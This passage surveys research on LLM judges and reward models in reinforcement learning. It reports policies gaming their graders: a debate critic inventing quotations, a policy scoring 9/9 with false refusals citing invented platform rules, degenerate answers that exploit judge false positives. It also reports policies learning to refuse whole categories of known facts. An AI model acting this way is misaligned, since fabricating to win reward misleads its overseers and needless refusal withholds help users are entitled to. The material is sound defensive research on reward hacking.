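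In early debate trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though that may be too few to explain a subtle error. They think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default. The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the solver lost, so it learned to find fault anyway. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Adding a rebuttal by the solver restored accuracy with the weakened judge to nearly the level of ordinary debate with the full judge.

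Debate training was also slower, because Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep it stable and only half of each batch trained the solver. They cite a concurrent project with a similar design in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The benefit may therefore depend on details such as the word limit.

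Two cheaper changes did worse than the ordinary setup. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led the policy to exploit it faster, which fits the finding by Tripathi and colleagues that style sways judges more when they compare answers. Making the policy write in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered peak accuracy and made the decline that followed steeper.

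Another result may explain why policies learn to persuade so readily. When the answer key supplied the reward, the policy did much better on its training problems than on new ones. When the judge supplied it, this gap was much smaller, even with a fifth of the training data. Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks for fooling the judge work on any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

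### Making the judge solve the problem first

Zhou found a simpler defence for problems that the judge can solve, which is to require the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate solution. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the candidate solution throughout. When it was only told to recompute the answer before grading, it still accepted 71.9%, seemingly because its recomputation followed the candidate solution.

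Zhou then used a stricter version of the judge as the training reward. It solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution and accepted only answers that matched its own. In checks during training, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy still didn't improve, but it barely changed in a comparison run that used the answer key, so the short training recipe may be the reason.

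The defence works because the judge in effect writes its own answer key. This requires a task with a short final answer and a judge that usually gets it right. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the GSM8K problems. On programming problems, the method helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge worse, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. Kenton and colleagues' judge solved two thirds of its problems, so it would probably reject many right answers under this rule.

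### Judges that reason before they grade

Essays and advice have no reference answer to check a response against. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that reasons at length is harder to exploit on such tasks. The researchers used a gold model, gpt-oss-120b, to score answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these had learned by imitating the gold model's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies with GRPO against each judge and had the gold model score the policies' answers.

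The table shows how well each judge agrees with the gold model on ordinary answers (100 is perfect agreement) and how gold scores changed for the policies trained against that judge.

| Judge | Agreement with gold model | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, immediate score, with the gold model's grading criteria | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
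| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold model | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold model | 89.3 | kept rising |

Agreement on ordinary answers didn't predict how well the trained policies would score. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, but policies trained against it scored far better than those trained against the 14B judges. Longer reasoning also helped. Policies badly exploited an 8B judge that had learned to reason for about 43 tokens, while one that used 200 did better and one that used about 980 did best.

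When Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers, they found that one policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had learned to trick the gold model with refusals. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits worth changing, the policy refused and claimed that platform rules prohibited writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and invented the text of the rule it had cited. The gold model reasoned that the refusal was correct and gave it 9 out of 9. The researchers inspected 100 outputs, all of which used this strategy. They rewrote the gold model's instructions to warn about it, but this did not help.

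The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. The policy, a small Llama model, ranked above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which scored 92.4%. Policies built on two other base models scored lower.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold model's reasoning is essential for training a good judge. A less favourable interpretation is that the judges learned the gold model's errors along with its reasoning, so answers that exploited a judge's errors also got high scores from the gold model. Judges that hadn't imitated the gold model would then have made different errors, and the gold model could give low scores to answers that exploited those. The experiment can't distinguish these interpretations, because the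 gold score is the only measure of quality throughout training and it was wrong about these answers. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute, and the judge needed as many GPUs as the policy it was training.

### Exposure: predicting which flaw comes first

A judge usually has several flaws, and a developer would like to know before training which one the policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with judges that compare an answer to the answer key. Some of these judges still accept degenerate answers, which contain no mathematics and may be meaningless text or just a claim to be correct. The researchers sorted these answers into 14 patterns and measured how often each judge accepted each pattern.

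GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the two rates:

exposure = N × p × FP

N is the number of answers per training step (256 in the experiments), p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FP is the judge's false-positive rate for the pattern. Exposure is the expected number of rewards per step for that pattern at the start of training.

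In one run, the starting policy produced pattern A in 2.16% of its answers and pattern B in 0.39%. The judge accepted A 61% of the time and B 90% of the time. Anyone who examined only the judge would have named B as the greater danger. The exposures are

A: 256 × 0.0216 × 0.61 = 3.4

B: 256 × 0.0039 × 0.90 = 0.9

The policy exploited A first, starting at step 50. Lyu and colleagues had also predicted when this would start, estimating step 81 with a 90% range of 43 to 151. Their formula, fitted to earlier runs, makes the starting step roughly proportional to 1/exposure.

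Pattern B began to spread 20 steps later and had replaced A by the end of the run. Once most responses in a group use pattern A, the group's average reward is close to A's acceptance rate. GRPO scores each response relative to that average, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often than A can still spread. In a repeat of the run with another random seed, the policy had stopped producing B by the time A dominated, and A stayed dominant. Exposure therefore predicts which flaw the policy exploits first, but not which one it is exploiting at the end of the run.

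### How well the predictions held

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy in 36 main runs with seven judges. In 12 of these runs, the policy came to exploit a degenerate pattern. The first pattern to take off was always the one with the highest exposure, which is the pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy produced it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and was the most frequently produced in 2. In 5 runs, it ranked highest on neither measure.

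The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three versions of the policy. To separate the explanations better, the researchers added six runs, each from its own starting policy. Each run had two main patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one and either the false-positive rate or the production rate predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

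They also tested what happens when a developer closes a loophole, using four further runs in which a rule rejected one pattern regardless of the judge's verdict. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern to be exploited in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had originally been exploited first, another took its place within 10 to 20 extra steps.

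In the run where exposure failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's ordinary answers 26% of the time, so the policy gained little by producing the pattern. A score based on FP minus the ordinary acceptance rate accounts for this, and it separated exploited patterns from the rest slightly better than exposure did.

The same reasoning explains why the policy exploited degenerate patterns only on hard problems. The researchers ran 12 matched pairs of experiments that differed only in difficulty. In seven pairs a pattern took off on the hard problems alone, and in none did one take off on the easy problems. In a group of eight with a share q of accepted answers, an accepted answer's reward, after GRPO has scaled it against the group, is

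√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.87 and 0.70 respectively. (These values are slightly lower than in the earlier GRPO example because the formula uses the sample standard deviation.) An accepted exploit therefore pushed the policy more than twice as hard on hard problems, because few honest answers in the group earned a reward.

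### Planted patterns and natural ones

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the 14 patterns in the policy, because without planting they appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Even if a judge had accepted every one of those answers, the total exposure would have been below 0.03, about one-seventieth of the lowest exposure at which a pattern spread. Three runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. To plant the patterns, the researchers fine-tuned the policy before reinforcement learning on its own correct answers, with some replaced by degenerate ones. In the main runs they replaced about a quarter of the answers and varied each pattern's share independently of how often the judges accepted it. In the six additional runs they replaced 3% to 3.8%.

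Planting the flaws makes it possible to change one factor at a time, which gives much stronger evidence that exposure matters than a correlation would. But because the flaws are planted, the experiments show which one the policy settles on when several are available, not how it would start producing them without help.

Some evidence comes from policies that nobody had seeded. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used a small reasoning model as a second check on answers that a rule-based grader had rejected. This raised the policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then fine-tuned the same model to grade better. Its recall on labelled test answers rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%. But during reinforcement learning the policy learned to exploit it, and the best average score was only 55.6%.

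Lyu and colleagues tested both versions of this grader with their planted policies. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it accepted one common degenerate pattern 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and the original in one, as their exposures predicted.

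Newer judges have fewer of these crude flaws. Of two 2026 Qwen models that Lyu and colleagues examined, one accepted essentially a single pattern, and the other accepted no pattern more than 1.5% of the time. These results don't show that the models are safe against Wang's kind of error, because the detectors deliberately ignored any answer containing real mathematical work. In Wang's experiments, the policy didn't have to discover that error, because it already produced fluent wrong solutions often. At the start, about 76% of the 0.5B policy's sampled answers were wrong and the 3B judge accepted 26.5% of those, so about 13 of the 64 answers in each step were mistakes that earned a reward.

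Measuring exposure also requires knowing which patterns to look for. Liu and colleagues' policies began to score much higher only after 700 to 1,000 steps, by which time at least one had developed its routine of false refusals. An audit of the starting policy would probably have found no examples of that routine.

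## How a judge's doubt about one category spreads: the capitals of former states

Wang's and Zhou's policies exploited judges that accepted wrong answers, but a judge can also do damage by rejecting right ones. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". In one case, a judge wrongly rejected eleven answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and the policy then refused nearly every question of that kind. The judge's verdict was the reward, with no separate reward model.

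### Why the judges had to be strict

Each run trained a policy, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, using GRPO with a KL penalty on 750 questions from one of three trivia datasets, then tested it on about 750 new ones. An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Under a perfect grader, answering therefore has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only when the answer is more likely right than wrong.

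The main judges were open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters that didn't see the reference answer. Each gave a probability that the answer was correct and accepted it if the probability exceeded a threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5 judge accepted 87% of Llama's right answers and 49% of its wrong ones on the dataset PopQA. If acceptance depends only on correctness, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

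0.87p + 0.49(1 − p) = 0.49 + 0.38p

This exceeds 0.5 once p is above about 3%, so almost any guess pays. Llama duly learned to answer 99% of new questions.

Yue and Vance tried raising the reward for abstaining to 0.85, but this matched the results of training with the answer key in only one of four combinations of judge and policy. Under the Qwen judge, the Qwen policy still abstained half as often as it did under the answer key and gave twice as many wrong answers. They also tried raising the judge's threshold until it accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At the 35% setting, the Qwen judge's threshold for Llama was 0.98, so the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic after giving it a probability of 0.96.

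A grader that accepts fewer answers than are right must reject some of the right ones. If it accepts a share A of all answers, and a share ρ of all answers are right, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. The strict Qwen judge accepted 37% of Llama's answers, while 83% of Llama's answers were right, so it had to reject at least 1 − 0.37/0.83 = 55% of the right answers. It actually rejected 56%. The judge's leanings therefore had little effect on how many right answers it rejected, but they determined which ones. A right answer now earned an average reward of 0.44, less than an abstention, so answering earned more than abstaining only on the kinds of question where the judge was more lenient.

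### Eleven rejections and a lost category

Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 correctly before training, and the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. To test what Llama learned from this, Yue and Vance wrote questions about 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former capitals and all 65 present-day ones.

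After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the former capitals it had known and to 1% of the present-day ones. It no longer named the capital of the Roman Empire, although all 32 answers sampled before training had been right, but it still answered "Astana" for Kazakhstan. Across four strict judges, Llama refused 89% to 98% of the former capitals it had known, and the Qwen policy refused 53% to 82%.

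Strictness alone explains part of this. In another test, the researchers graded with the answer key but rejected enough right answers at random that the policies abstained as often as they did under the judges. Llama then abstained on 50% of the former capitals and Qwen on 19%. The policies were probably less sure of these answers to begin with, so any pressure to abstain affected these answers early.

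To isolate the effect of the judge's doubt, Yue and Vance copied the Mistral judge's rejections onto the training questions and removed the judge from training. They then changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers about former states. They also ran a lenient version for Llama, copied from the Qwen judge at a threshold where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did.

| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama refuses, strict grader | Qwen refuses, strict grader | Llama refuses, lenient grader |
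|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | not run |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | not run |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

The strict figures can be rough because each is an average of two runs. With no rejections, one Llama run refused 9% of the former capitals and the other refused 54%. The lenient comparison is clearer, with 0% to 13% refused in three runs and 79% to 100% in the other three. Another control rejected whole categories of question, but not capitals. Those policies abstained on about two thirds or more of new questions but refused at most 2% of the former capitals.

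The reward scheme may explain why four rejections were enough for Llama. Answering a kind of question is worthwhile if the grader accepts more than half of the answers. Llama already failed to get five of the 17 former-state questions right, so with four right answers rejected, only eight of the 17 would earn a reward, just under half. A cut-off at one half would also lead a policy to refuse nearly all or nearly none of a category when the judge rejects only some of the right answers. The strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, but the policy it trained refused 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones. The explanation is incomplete, since Qwen refused only 41% after the same four rejections.

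### Knowledge withheld, and a loss that averages hide

The trained policies could still produce most of the capitals they had refused to give. Yue and Vance blocked the first token of "I don't know", then did the same for other refusals until the model gave an answer. Under the four strict judges, Llama then gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused to answer about, and Qwen for 90%. Most of these answers were the same as before training.

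Overall accuracy and abstention rates would not have revealed the problem. At matched abstention rates, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections. The judges mostly changed which questions the policies refused. In the lenient experiment with hand-set verdicts, the policies that lost the category abstained on 6% of new PopQA questions, slightly less than the 8% for those that kept it, so comparing abstention rates would have suggested that the wrong policies had the problem.

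A developer could also choose a damaging threshold for good reasons. When the threshold was set so that the Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama scored 81 out of 100 on new questions, against 82 at the default threshold, and gave only a third as many wrong answers. But it refused to name 42% of the former states' capitals it had known, with individual runs ranging from 10% to 68%.

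Other categories were affected too. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama refused to answer 83% of those it had been sure of and got right before training with the strict judges, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. On questions about people's occupations, the strict judges did less harm than random rejections, with Llama refusing 56% instead of 95%.

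Yue and Vance recommend scoring the untrained policy's most consistent answers with the judge and counting the rejections by category. For Llama at the strictest setting, these counts predicted fairly well which categories the policies would later refuse most (a rank correlation of 0.65). At the more lenient setting that a developer would probably prefer, the correlation was only 0.14, so checking refusals by category after training is safer.

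### Why errors about single answers stay where they are

When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy often memorised it for that question, but the error barely affected its answers to new questions. Judges accepted wrong answers from policies they had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones.

The contrast was sharper with an artificial grader that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a scrambling function that left no pattern to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policies' wrong answers on training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

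Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation based on how training combines many questions into one update. Each wrong verdict pushes the model's parameters in some direction. 100 pushes of size 1 add up to about √100 = 10 if their directions are unrelated, and to 100 if they all point the same way. The useful signal from correct verdicts also adds up across questions, so it outgrows unrelated errors but not errors that share a direction.

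They tested this on mathematics problems by comparing the update from faulty grades with the update from the answer key. The score is 1 when the two updates point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Flipping 20% of the grades at random left the score at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule based on the answer's length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% by that rule made it slightly negative. Memorisation still happens when training repeats a question. In most of Yue and Vance's runs, each question came up about five times, and the model memorised wrong answers during the repeats.

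An error can spread if it depends on something the policy can recognise in a new question or in its own answer. A grader that rewarded long wrong answers had 67% as much effect on new questions as on training questions. The figure was at least 77% for a grader that rejected certain categories, and 1% for the grader whose errors had no pattern. This fits Wang's results, where policies fooled their judges on new problems with fluent wrong solutions. A direct test found no clear difference between how much wrong rejections and wrong acceptances spread.

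Wrong rejections can be fairly harmless if the policy can avoid them without giving up. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every right answer written in English, one policy switched to Chinese and still learned the arithmetic. But a policy can't change the question it is given, so if the grader rejects all answers about former states, the policy can earn a reward only by abstaining.

### What better-informed graders add

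Three graders had better information: the answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the Qwen judge with the reference answer in its prompt. Policies trained on their grades refused no more than 2% of the questions about capitals of former states. Training on these grades also raised Llama's score on new PopQA questions from 80.7 to between 83.7 and 85.9.

Most of this gain was available without training. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and had it abstain on the questions where the fewest answers agreed, at the same rate as the trained policy. Equal rates matter because, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out, a model may look very accurate by answering only the questions it is surest about. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored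 0.3 points above it and those trained with the reference-reading judge scored 1.0 above, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. Training does remove the need to sample 32 answers to every question.

Training with the better-informed graders corrected a few facts. Per hundred new questions, 1.5 to 2.0 answers went from wrong to right and 1.1 to 1.5 went from right to wrong. Policies trained on their own votes, with no outside information, also changed some answers. The better graders' knowledge added 0.4 to 1.2 corrected answers per hundred compared with those policies. Verdicts on 750 questions can teach a policy little about unrelated facts, and the KL penalty also kept the policy close to its original answers.

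### A jury with the same doubts

A majority vote among five judges didn't protect the category. The researchers set this jury to accept 35% of answers, as the single judges did. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members, but still rejected ten or eleven of the 12 right answers about former states. The policies trained with this jury then refused to give 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known. The judges shared the doubt. When one judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A looser jury rejected only two to four of the 12, but nobody trained a policy with it.

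Judge panels used for evaluation show similar overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% together. More sophisticated vote-combining methods closed at most 11% of such gaps.

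Choosing more varied judges helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, which made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, up from 1.9. But three of the leading models alone were more accurate (93.3%) than the mixed panel (91.5%). Voting, like ensembling reward models, removes only the errors on which the members differ.

### The policy's own vote as the reward

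Since the graders' knowledge added so little, Yue and Vance tried self-voting, a reward that used no judge and no labels. They sampled 32 answers to each training question before training began. If at least 20 agreed, that answer was treated as correct, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across both policies and all three datasets, self-voting averaged 0.2 points below the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). Qwen refused to name 9% of the former capitals it had known, and Llama refused to name 11%.

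This near-tie slightly overstates how well self-voting did, because one of the answer keys was poor. The key for the NQ-open dataset required matching text and rejected 37% to 39% of right answers. Self-voting beat the key there, but averaged 1.2 points below it on the other two datasets. The comparison also excludes four of the six Qwen runs with the NQ-open key, because they ended up refusing every question. According to *KARL* (2026), this can happen because learning stops once every answer in a GRPO group is an abstention. Unlike the policies that lost one category, these four had also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they were right on 4% of questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

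Self-voting did worst with Qwen on the TriviaQA dataset, where it scored 3.4 points below the key. Qwen was overconfident there, and when 20 to 25 of its 32 samples agreed, the answer was right only 47% of the time. The vote therefore rewarded guesses when Qwen should have abstained. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but a developer needs some labelled questions to discover that the threshold is wrong.

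Self-voting is riskier when the votes are updated during training, as in most earlier work. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that this drives the policy towards its initial majority answer, whether right or wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model was trained this way on science questions. Its reward rose sharply, and then it got worse at the task, while a version specialised in mathematics stayed stable on mathematics. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that taking more samples per vote made the collapse happen sooner.

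Fixing the votes in advance avoids that feedback but may teach less. On mathematics, Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as updated votes but provided much less of the useful training signal. After 20 steps, updated votes had raised the accuracy of the policy's majority answer on a mathematics benchmark from 74.7% to 77.2%, while the answer key had raised it to 84.5%. Yue and Vance's task, however, mainly required the policy to learn when to abstain, and its own agreement rate already contained most of the information needed for that.

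### Reward models, longer answers and stronger judges

A separate reward model might not pass on a judge's doubt in the same way. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same question, so if a judge marks down every answer about the Roman Empire equally, the comparison between them doesn't change. The doubt matters only when one of the answers is "I don't know", because the judge would then favour it. A reward model trained on enough of those pairs could learn to prefer abstention for the whole category. This is an inference, since Yue and Vance trained no reward models.

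*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) offers some indirect support for this idea. It trained reward models for simulated robots on labels whose errors depended on features of the movements. In some settings these errors badly hurt a method designed to filter out random mistakes, and methods with no such filter did better in most settings. These experiments are still quite different from a judge that doubts a whole category of question.

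The evidence is also limited to short factual questions with a single way to abstain. A policy writing an essay or giving advice could respond to a judge's doubt by hedging or covering less, which would be harder to count. Yue and Vance looked for a suitable open-ended task using 1,700 harmless and harmful requests, but the judges' wrong rejections didn't cluster by category, so Yue and Vance didn't train a policy on those requests. Three smaller policies showed the same spread of rejections on factual questions, though more weakly.

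Stronger judges may avoid the problem if developers don't have to make them so strict. With Sonnet at its default setting, neither policy refused to name any former capital it had been able to name. Giving a judge the reference answers did not always prevent the problem. When the researchers forced that judge to accept only 35% of answers, Llama's refusals again fell disproportionately on former states, by 22 percentage points more than random rejections would explain, though Qwen's did not. They did not test Sonnet at a comparably strict setting.

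## Pre-training on forum votes, then fine-tuning on human comparisons

Lee and colleagues proposed training on AI labels first and then on human ones. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had earlier tried a similar order with an even cheaper source of labels in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In a stage called preference model pre-training, a reward model learns from millions of comparisons taken from public websites before it is trained on any labels made for the task. They hoped the model would then need far fewer human comparisons.

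### Turning votes and reverted edits into pairs

Most of the pairs, 5.8 million, came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number

They added 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer, and gave −1 to answers with a negative vote total. They then paired two answers to the same question with different scores and treated the higher-scoring one as better. Because of the logarithm, popular answers need a large difference in votes to form a pair. Answers with 3 and 7 upvotes score 2 and 3, so they can be paired, but answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both score 7.

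Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit. Each pair consisted of two comment threads that were identical up to the last comment, and the thread whose last comment had more upvotes counted as better. The researchers used only communities they considered good, such as AskHistorians. The last 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia and involved no votes. When editors undo suspected vandalism, they often say so in the edit note. The vandalised and restored versions of the section formed a pair, and the restored version counted as better.

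### What the extra stage added

The researchers pre-trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on these pairs, then fine-tuned them on seven smaller datasets. One contained human comparisons of summaries, one tested common sense about everyday events, and five tested ethical judgement. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the pre-training clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less.

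The format of the pairs also mattered. Askell and colleagues got better results when they replaced each comparison of two texts, A and B, with two comparisons of a text against itself under different labels. If A was better than B, the new pairs were

"GOOD: A" beats "BAD: A"

"BAD: B" beats "GOOD: B"

The reward model now classified each text on its own as "good" or not, instead of ranking it against another text. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, reward models pre-trained this way were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than those pre-trained on ordinary rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points.

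This surprised some of the researchers, since the final task was also a ranking. They suspected that a reward model trained on rankings learns the forum's detailed ranking and then has to unlearn the parts that don't fit the new task. To test this, they gave 676 two-letter symbols an arbitrary ranking, pre-trained models on scrambled versions of it, and fine-tuned them on the original. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more fine-tuning data the models needed. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, the pre-trained models did worse than a model with no pre-training. Pre-training that only divided the symbols into a good half and a bad half worked about as well as pre-training on a moderately scrambled ranking. Free labels can therefore do harm if their ranking differs too much from the one people want.

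Pre-training only on comparisons drawn from the votes helped reward models when there was little fine-tuning data, but with more data they fell behind models that had skipped this stage. Askell and colleagues fixed this by also training the models to predict the better text word by word, as in ordinary language-model training. Word prediction alone did no better than skipping the stage, so the benefit came from the combination. The researchers think a model trained only on comparisons picks up superficial cues such as length or common words, and that predicting the text makes it learn more about the content.

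Combining two reward models for summaries, one pre-trained on Reddit and the other on Stack Exchange, raised accuracy by only about half a point. Pre-training on different forums before fine-tuning on the same human labels apparently didn't make the models' mistakes different enough for an ensemble to help much.

These experiments measured only how well reward models ranked pairs. Anthropic then used this pre-training stage in a full RLHF system, as part of the project that produced its helpfulness dataset. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained reward models in the same three steps: language-model training, then the forum and Wikipedia pairs, then human comparisons of an assistant's replies. They then trained policies against these reward models.

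### Why Stack Exchange worked better than Reddit or Quora

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, scaled the idea up to 15 million pairs and models with up to 72 billion parameters. To choose a forum, they trained three 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reward models, one each on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, and measured how often each model picked the better answer on several benchmarks.

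| Training pairs | Chatbot users' choices | Questions with checkable answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 63.5 | 64.1 | 84.9 | 73.5 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

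Stack Exchange was clearly the best of the three, and its advantage didn't depend on covering many subjects, since the mathematics site alone did about as well. Training on pairs only one or two votes apart produced roughly as good a reward model as training on pairs eleven or more votes apart, except on RewardBench, where the models scored 79.9% and 85.2% respectively.

Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to Stack Exchange's stricter moderation. For the filtered rows in the table, they used an existing reward model to remove every pair that it ranked differently from the voters. This greatly improved the results for Quora but barely changed those for Stack Exchange, which suggests that Stack Exchange's votes were more reliable. Filtered Quora data did about as well as filtered Stack Exchange data, so Quora's questions and answers were probably good enough and its votes were the main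 problem. Wang and colleagues did not report results for filtered Reddit data.

Filtering also leaves only labels that agree with the existing reward model, so training on them partly copies that model's judgements. The researchers also trained reward models on the discarded pairs, keeping the voters' labels, and these scored only 16% to 20% on RewardBench. They argue that such disagreements reflect genuine human preferences and that forum data shouldn't be treated as noisy. But every label on the discarded pairs is the opposite of the one the existing reward model would give, so a model trained on them will learn to reverse its judgements whether or not the voters were right.

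### What improved with more votes

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once. They measured the Bradley–Terry loss on three kinds of test.

In the first kind of test, one answer had a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error or a well-written reply to a different question. The loss on these tests fell steadily at every model size as the number of training pairs grew. The second kind used mathematics, programming, science and other questions with checkable answers. The 1.5B model didn't improve on any of these tests, the 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the 72B model improved on all of them. This fits the earlier result that only large models benefited from pre-training on votes.

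The third kind measured agreement with people's or GPT-4's preferences between open-ended answers. At every model size, the loss soon stopped falling, and on some tests it rose. The loss depends on the reward model's confidence as well as its rankings, so it can rise even if the rankings don't get worse. Suppose the model ranks 65% of pairs correctly. If the two scores in a pair always differ by 1, the average loss is 0.66. If they always differ by 3, the average loss is 1.10, although the rankings are the same.

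Wang and colleagues found that length explained part of the result. Early in training, the 72B model's style of judgement was still changing, and like the smaller models it relied too much on length. In their analysis of new Stack Exchange pairs, accuracy started at 82% when the longer answer had won the vote and 57% when the shorter one had. With more training, accuracy rose on the pairs where the shorter answer had won and stayed about the same on the others. Chatbot users and GPT-4 tend to like longer answers, so a reward model that learns to rely less on length can agree with them less.

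More votes reduced the reward models' bias toward longer answers, although systematic errors usually don't average out with more labels. The bias shrank because much of it didn't come from the votes. Voters also preferred longer answers, but less strongly than the models did, so more votes could correct the models' exaggeration but not the voters' own preference.

When the researchers adjusted statistically for length and formatting, the 72B model beat the 7B model on most of the preference tests. More training data still didn't help, so length was only part of the problem. The rest may come from a real difference between what Stack Exchange voters reward and what chatbot users want.

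### Fine-tuning after the votes

The researchers then fine-tuned the reward models on three smaller datasets and compared them with models that had not been pre-trained on votes. The table shows accuracy without and with the vote stage, adjusted for length and formatting. The first two columns of results are averages of the paper's individual scores on eight tests with checkable answers.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B, checkable answers | 72B, checkable answers | 72B, chatbot users' choices |
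|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 67.3 → 69.9 | 69.7 → 74.9 | 64.8 → 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 68.1 → 70.1 | 72.2 → 75.5 | 65.1 → 66.9 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 72.4 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.0 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

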